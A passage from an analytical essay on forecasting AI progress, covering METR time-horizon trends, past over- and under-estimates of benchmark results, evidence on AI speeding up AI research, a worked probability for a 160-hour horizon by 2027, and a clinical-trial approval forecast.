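Later analyses suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could bias the growth rate by making those tasks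 look shorter than they would be for ordinary professionals.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the acceleration in the shorter windows may come from measuring progress by task length.

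In April and May 2026, LEAP's panel forecast the same trend by estimating how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's medians imply a doubling time of about 210 days, close to the average since 2019. Three months earlier, METR had published faster doubling times of 131 and 89 days, which would have given forecasts of 5.8 and 11 hours. It was not unreasonable to prefer the long average, since a few fast years can be noise. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) noted the faster pace early in the year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to scale up a training method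 called reinforcement learning. Growth of ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that METR reported in November, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

Ajeya Cotra, who placed third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Despite a strong record the year before, Cotra judged within weeks that the forecasts about software were much too conservative, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes. A later scoring, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), also covers a forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which Cotra first counted as wrong and then found more ambiguous.

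### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts of AI have been too optimistic. The economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. These forecasts are famous because they failed, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

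*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the record was about 75%, and it was only 80.9% at the end of the year. They also read the scenario's steepest curve as putting the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos had not quite reached that in May 2026, so this forecast was at least four months early.

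Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over a quarter of that. Greenblatt measured a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025. At that rate, models would reach eight hours about eight months after GPT-5.

By another measure, progress may now be ahead of *AI 2027*. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets this as putting progress several months ahead of the scenario. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If it is right, the scenario was too slow on research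 speed even though it was too fast on benchmark dates, which makes it hard to say whether it was optimistic overall.

The largest gap between forecast and reality is in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs when their own staff use it. One projection, converted from a general index of AI ability, put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

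Part of that gap comes from the projection, because METR's 27 hours in November is a 50% horizon. If the ratio between the two horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about five hours, which is still some 25 times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while employees hand over jobs that are vague, depend on context or may be impossible. An accurate extension of METR's trend could therefore be a very poor forecast of how much work a company can delegate, though Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

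Investors also tend to expect developments in AI too soon. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a review by the report's own writers, says their misses were more about timing than direction. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss, though spending later passed that amount.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about AI but underestimated AI revenue, which was almost twice what even this bullish group had expected. The revenue result is evidence against the generalization that forecasters underrate what AI can do and overrate how quickly people will adopt it.

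### Why the errors leaned towards slowness

Of 14 forecasts of test results described above, 12 were too low: three of Hypermind's four, all four from the 2022 tournament, four of the AI Digest's five, and LEAP's forecast on programming. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than 1%. The errors weren't independent, and two of the 12 forecasts were near misses, but the forecasts did tend to be too low.

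Forecasters seem to have anchored on low starting scores. In 2021 only a couple of models had attempted MATH, and a participant in the contests recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record beside the question. A commenter on Steinhardt's results suggested looking up how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed soon after release, a base rate that anyone could have calculated in 2021. Scores on LAMBADA, for example, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

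They also worked from outdated information. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters initially gave a 5% chance that the top score on the MATH benchmark would pass 55% by 2024. Google had published a score of 50.3% at about the time of those forecasts, and few of them had noticed. The participant who recalled Hypermind's display declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. Companies finish models long before they announce them, so outsiders' information lags, which pushes their forecasts toward underestimating progress.

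The choice of which questions to report also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Suppose forecasters give 10% to each of 100 unrelated events and ten happen. A report on only those ten would show that forecasters gave an average of 10% to events that happened, even though their calibration was perfect. The tournament's average of 9.7% could be misleading in the same way, because it leaves out other indicators of AI progress among the 38 questions. But this selection doesn't fully explain the low average, because three of the four outcomes are scores on a scale, and a calibrated forecaster's results should fall above the median half the time.

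The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Organisers need questions with clear answers, so they choose tests that a computer can mark. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success. The easiest questions to score are therefore about the abilities that improve fastest. METR's November update added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. With more tasks like these in the question set, the 2021–2025 forecasters would probably appear to have underestimated progress by less.

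AI ability also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" needs a scale with equal steps, like degrees of temperature, and that no measure of AI has such a scale. Fithian's finding about short and long tasks is an example. A forecast of a benchmark score can be right or wrong, but whether AI progressed faster than expected also depends on which scale is used.

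### RAND's verdict on the methods

Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models that project AI ability from computing power. They concluded that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check forecasters' calibration, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that few independent researchers have tested the most influential models. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and its authors checked the claims and every reference.

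Forecasts from surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but treating these methods as independent overstates the strength of that signal. Survey respondents, market traders and modellers all watched the same releases and read one another's work, and ChatGPT surprised all three groups. Their agreement shows that they took the same evidence seriously, but it isn't three separate pieces of evidence.

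Their practical advice is sounder. They want forecasters to predict intermediate milestones whose outcomes will be known soon, and governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. One example is an AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. They also suggest asking how a forecast would change under different policies, since a 20% probability alone doesn't help an official choose between two courses of action.

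The remaining medium-term questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

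## Building a forecast of an AI-enabled capability jump

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI test results have been too low. Forecasters started from old scores, relied on a single view of the trend, or shared the same mistaken assumption. Working through six steps in order guards against each of these errors.

1. Write a question that an outsider could settle from published information.
2. Find the base rate, and ask whether the process behind it has changed.
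3. Extend the best-measured trend, using at least two fitting windows.
4. Ask experts what would break the trend, and how likely that is.
5. Compare the result with a median of other forecasts or a market price.
6. Record the number and the reasons for it, and set dates for revising it.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence against simpler rules, but good forecasters already work in roughly this way. For the LEAP panel, the superforecaster Dan Mayland predicted the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland first checked the question's wording, including whether the engineering body that defines "Level 4" autonomy might redefine it before the question closed. The starting figure was 0.27% at the end of 2024, which covered only Waymo. Doubling it every year gives Mayland's forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3%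 for 2030.

Mayland then considered how the forecast could be too low or too high. Tesla might turn a large existing fleet into driverless taxis almost at once, or an accident might provoke regulators. One year without growth would halve the 2030 figure. The panel's experts gave a median of 7.3% for 2027, more than three times Mayland's figure. Mayland suspected that they had relied on the fast pace of AI progress and overlooked the slower process of winning approval city by city.

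### Matching the method to the question

The table sets the methods against the kinds of question they suit, with the most telling result from each method's record.

| Question | Method | What it adds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which field will produce a breakthrough? | Bursts of papers and citations | Topics that no panel had to nominate | Judges accepted 17 of 18 flags from 1994–1997, but nobody has counted the misses |
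| Which field will produce a breakthrough? | Horizon scan by a panel | Topics with few papers so far | 12% of one magazine's checkable picks became large markets; organisers who graded their own scan found that 73% of topics had at least moderate effects |
| Will this project succeed? | Past success rate of similar projects | A starting figure that needs no theory | Sound while conditions last, but about 70 times too low for famous mathematical problems in 2026 |
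| Will this project succeed? | Review panel, or a market among specialists | Knowledge of the particular case | Markets were right about 73% of replications, but no better than chance on 22 new hypotheses |
| When will a milestone arrive? | Expert survey that asks for probabilities | Obstacles and conditions that the data don't show | 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead came close to the date, against 14% of longer ones |
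| How much will a measured quantity change? | Trend fitted over two or more windows | A central path and a range of error | Beat experts on energy costs; for AI time horizons, different windows gave 9 to 117 hours |
| Will it happen within a year or so? | Median of a tournament, or AI forecasters | Fresh news, and fewer individual errors | Professionals and bots tied in summer 2026, but medians missed the AI scores of 2022–2025 |

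Nobody has run all these methods on the same questions, so the table can't rank them. A forecast of a capability jump usually needs several of them. A trend gives the likely level, experts suggest what might change it, and a past success rate helps estimate the odds of any step that depends on a single project.

### A question about a month of work

One question to forecast is whether a public AI model will reach a time horizon of 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks of skilled human work, by the end of 2027. That is roughly the multiweek threshold at which Sarma and colleagues proposed that governments revise their plans.

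One version that outsiders could settle is whether METR will have published, by 31 December 2027, a central estimate of at least 160 hours for the 50% time horizon of a publicly available model. The question has to specify the 50% horizon because the 80% horizon is several times shorter. The deadline has to apply to METR's publication date because testing takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to test every model. In August 2026, METR still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the question should state that later corrections don't count.

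The base rate here is the pace since 2019, one doubling about every seven months. A forecaster then has to judge whether AI has changed the process that produced this pace, which depends on the field. In August 2026 METR compared discovery rates across several fields. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat. Publicly recorded discoveries of faster algorithms had not clearly sped up, and AI had contributed only a small share of the progress in a well-known contest to train a small language model quickly.

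METR found the lack of progress on algorithms somewhat puzzling. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than on searches for better algorithms, or AI companies may be keeping their algorithmic improvements secret. The second possibility matters more here, because better algorithms inside those companies help lengthen time horizons. Such checks also go out of date quickly. METR published its assessment of mathematics only weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof.

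### How soon the trend gets there

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching 160 hours takes log₂(160/27), or about 2.6, doublings. A little over 13 months remained until the end of 2027, so the horizon reaches 160 hours by then if it doubles every 5.2 months or faster.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, its current pace, it reaches the threshold in late August 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in May 2028. METR (2026) published fits over three time windows in January. The middle window, which starts in 2023, gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, and a date in October 2027. The forecast therefore depends on whether progress slows to roughly its older pace.

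Some researchers think it will slow further than that. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The best models at that point had horizons of between an hour and a half and two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours when the paper came out in February 2026.

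The S-curve fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But it had an extra parameter, and measuring errors in minutes gives most of the weight to the few newest models. METR objected that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling enormously. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They are right that past data alone can't rule out a plateau, even though the one they fitted did not appear.

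If asked what could break the trend, experts would probably also mention a shortage of computing power, a deliberate pause in development, and a decision by companies not to release their best models. Withholding models would prevent the forecast question from resolving yes without slowing AI progress.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest argument for a faster trend is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, each doubling could take less time than the one before, and any trend fitted to past data would underestimate future progress.

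METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled made this argument much more prominent. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. They now all expect that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

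They based that date on several estimates. Extending the recent pace of progress gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, and a later date if those histories must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

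These results are not independent, because several of them start from METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's part would be about 1.2, the same figure Lifland and colleagues use for May. In that case, their earlier forecasts would not have been surprising failures.

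Staff reports are even weaker evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

Evidence from ordinary work also supports caution. Naam found that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, even when comparing the same models rather than the best model at each date. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based projections implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Anthropic's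 internal figures, which Naam lacked, might be better. A model that does the routine parts of research well can also speed it up without replacing anyone.

Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, almost exactly the 109 days that METR calculated for 2024–2025 on its original tasks, so the pace of the public trend has not doubled. But part of the earlier growth fell in the easy stretch that Fithian identified, so the same doubling time on longer tasks may represent faster underlying progress.

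AI is probably speeding up AI research, but nobody outside the companies can measure well by how much. A forecaster should give some weight to further acceleration but not base the whole forecast on it. The dispute matters less for the 160-hour question, because at the current pace AI would reach the threshold four months before the deadline.

### Turning the paces into a probability

The table gives five possible paces for 2027, with weights chosen by judgement. The third column shows the horizon each pace implies at the end of the year. A measured horizon could easily be off by a factor of two, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The fourth column therefore assumes the measured value follows a bell curve around the forecast, with a standard deviation of one doubling. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, for example, the forecast of about 350 hours is 1.1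 doublings above 160 hours, so the measured horizon has an 87% chance of passing 160 hours.

| Doubling time | Weight | Horizon at end of 2027 | Chance of passing 160 hours | Chance METR publishes the result, if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (AI speeds up research further) | 15% | 1,100 hours | over 99% | 40% |
| 3.6 months (current pace) | 25% | 350 hours | 87% | 60% |
| 4.3 months (pace since 2023) | 25% | 230 hours | 70% | 70% |
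| 6.4 months (pace since 2019) | 25% | 113 hours | 31% | 80% |
| 12 months (sharp slowdown) | 10% | 58 hours | 7% | 80% |

The weighted average of these chances is 63%. The shortest of METR's January fits did worst against the November result, which is a reason not to put most of the weight on the latest fast pace, though it is only one test. Moving 10 points of weight from the current pace to the pace since 2019 lowers the average by about 6 points.

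The last column covers the possibility that the measure fails. To measure a 160-hour horizon, METR needs tasks much longer than that, and it needs to know how long people take to complete them. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, according to Fithian. At $100 an hour, four attempts at a 300-hour task would cost $120,000, and twenty such tasks would cost $2.4 million. Each attempt would also occupy a skilled person for almost two months. METR could do this in time only if it started early. Six months passed between its May 2026 warning about the old tasks and its results on harder ones.

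Time horizons may also stop making sense for tasks this long. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in Planned Obsolescence that teams routinely split up month-long projects but can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job. A 160-hour task may be a collection of shorter ones, and a colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead measuring how long a whole team would need.

Measurement is most likely to fail when progress is fastest. If horizons doubled every 2.5 months, they would pass 1,000 hours, about half a year of work, and METR would almost certainly lack the tasks to measure them. Subtracting a flat amount for this risk would ignore the link between fast progress and failed measurement, so the forecast multiplies through the last column row by row, which gives 38%.

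An official who wants to know whether AI will be able to do a month's software work should use the 63% total, while someone betting on METR's published figure should use the 38% total. Rewording the forecast question would narrow the gap, for example by also counting a statement from METR that a model exceeds the longest horizon it can measure, provided that limit is at least 160 hours.

A change in METR's method could also decide the question. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28–47%. If METR adopted this correction, a 27-hour horizon would become 35 to 40 hours, and at the current pace models would reach the threshold one or two months sooner.

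### Combining several forecasts

The squared error of an average of several forecasts equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The variance of the forecasts is 0.06, so the average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. By this measure, the average forecast never does worse than picking a forecaster at random would do on average, though it may do worse than the best forecaster.

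The gain shrinks when forecasters make the same mistakes. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ at 0.6, averaging four forecasters reduces the variance to 70% of one person's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 60%. Shared errors like these are why the 2022 tournament's medians missed all four AI outcomes. A fifth forecast that also starts from METR's graph will help very little, but one from somebody who studies how companies use AI would probably help more.

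Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy worked well in IARPA's contest on world events, but it requires each forecaster to have a long record on similar questions. The experts who were most accurate on AI in the 2022 tournament were less accurate than others on climate technology. Until forecasters have answered dozens of scored questions about AI, weighting them equally is safer.

The forecast also depends on whether a forecaster averages the doubling times or the probabilities. The weighted average of the five doubling times in the table is 5.15 months, which puts the horizon almost exactly at 160 hours on the last day of 2027 and suggests a chance of about 51%. Averaging the probabilities gives 63%. Averaging the probabilities is correct, because the single 12-month case raises the average doubling time a lot but adds only its own 10% to the chance of missing the deadline.

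Outside forecasts provide a check on the result. The LEAP panel's spring forecast implied a doubling about every 210 days, which would put the chance of passing 160 hours at about 26%. Much of what the panel forecast for all of 2026 happened within weeks, which is a reason to discount its forecast. The forecast pace is also nearly the same as the pace since 2019, which already has a quarter of the weight, so adding the panel's forecast in full would count the same estimate twice.

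### Signs to watch, and when to revise

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if major capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. The time horizon is currently growing about tenfold a year, so a review every three months is more sensible. A forecaster should also decide in advance how much each possible result would change the forecast.

In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the METR time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours if METR could measure it. The November figure was 27 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the revised guess isn't plainly wrong, but the original forecast was much closer to the published figure. The interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate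 was so wide that this one result justified only a modest change to the forecast.

The same caution applies in 2027. If METR reports a horizon of 120 hours on 1 July, roughly what the current pace implies, and the error is one doubling, the combined weight of the two slowest cases in the table would fall from 35% to about 23%. Several results in a row, or a result on a different kind of task, would justify a larger change.

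Other signs, such as a falling cost per solved problem, may appear before the horizon moves. This figure equals the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $50 and 6% succeed, each solution costs about $830. The figure can fall steadily before any famous problem is solved. The warning comes when it drops below what a specialist would charge for the same work. Forecasters can calculate it only if companies publish their failures as well as their successes, as OpenAI did when it reported how many of its 4,000 problems had yielded results.

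Counts of discoveries are another sign of a capability jump, but a large rise may overstate the practical effect. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of newly reported software flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose 10%. Attackers often exploit flaws months after they are disclosed, so the increase in exploited flaws may still grow to match the increase in reported ones.

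Results from unreleased models give the earliest warning, but outsiders see them least often. The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was internal to OpenAI. Public models can also understate what a company has. Anthropic, for example, deliberately limited how much its Fable 5 model would help with building frontier models. An internal result may be enough to settle a question about whether anyone will solve a scientific problem, but for a question about public models it is an early hint that still depends on a release.

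Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Companies are best placed to track this share, but each has competitive reasons not to publish it. Until they agree on a common measure, an outside forecaster should treat one company's figure as a reason to investigate further, not as enough on its own to revise those assumptions.

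### A forecast where patients set the pace

Some AI-enabled advances depend on steps, such as clinical trials, that faster computing barely shortens. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The drug's Phase 3 trial began on 9 September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). A forecaster could ask whether any national regulator will approve it by the end of 2030.

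A past success rate is the right starting point, because AI has finished its main part and the remaining steps are the same as for any other drug. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that 59% of programmes that reached Phase 3 were approved. The industry group BIO's figures for 2011–2020 imply about 52%, since 57.8% of programmes passed Phase 3 and regulators approved 90.6% of the applications that followed.

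Lung fibrosis drugs have done worse than average in Phase 3. Of five with results from large Phase 3 trials between 2021 and 2025, nerandomilast and inhaled treprostinil worked, while ziritaxestat, zinpentraxin alfa and pamrevlumab failed. Five cases are too few to replace the general rate, but they justify lowering it to about 45%. Rentosertib's encouraging earlier trial is not a reason to raise it, because that trial treated only 71 patients for 12 weeks, and most drugs that reach Phase 3 also had promising Phase 2 results.

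The timing is tight but feasible. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, or between September 2029 and September 2030. Nerandomilast took about three years from its first Phase 3 patient in 2022 to US approval in 2025. Recruitment could be slow, so a 70% chance of meeting the deadline if the drug works seems reasonable. The forecast is then 0.45 × 0.70, or about 32%. Pessimistic inputs of 40% and 50% would give 20%, and optimistic inputs of 59% and 80% would give 47%.

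Faster AI would change this forecast very little. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them for long enough to see whether their lungs decline more slowly, and then wait for a regulator's decision. If AI cut several months from analysing the data and writing the application, the chance of meeting the deadline might rise from 70% to 80%, and the forecast from 32% to 36%. Most of the useful news will come on the day the trial results come out, so the forecast should stay near a third until then, barring delays. It should then fall almost to zero or rise to around 80%, with the exact figure depending on how much time remains.
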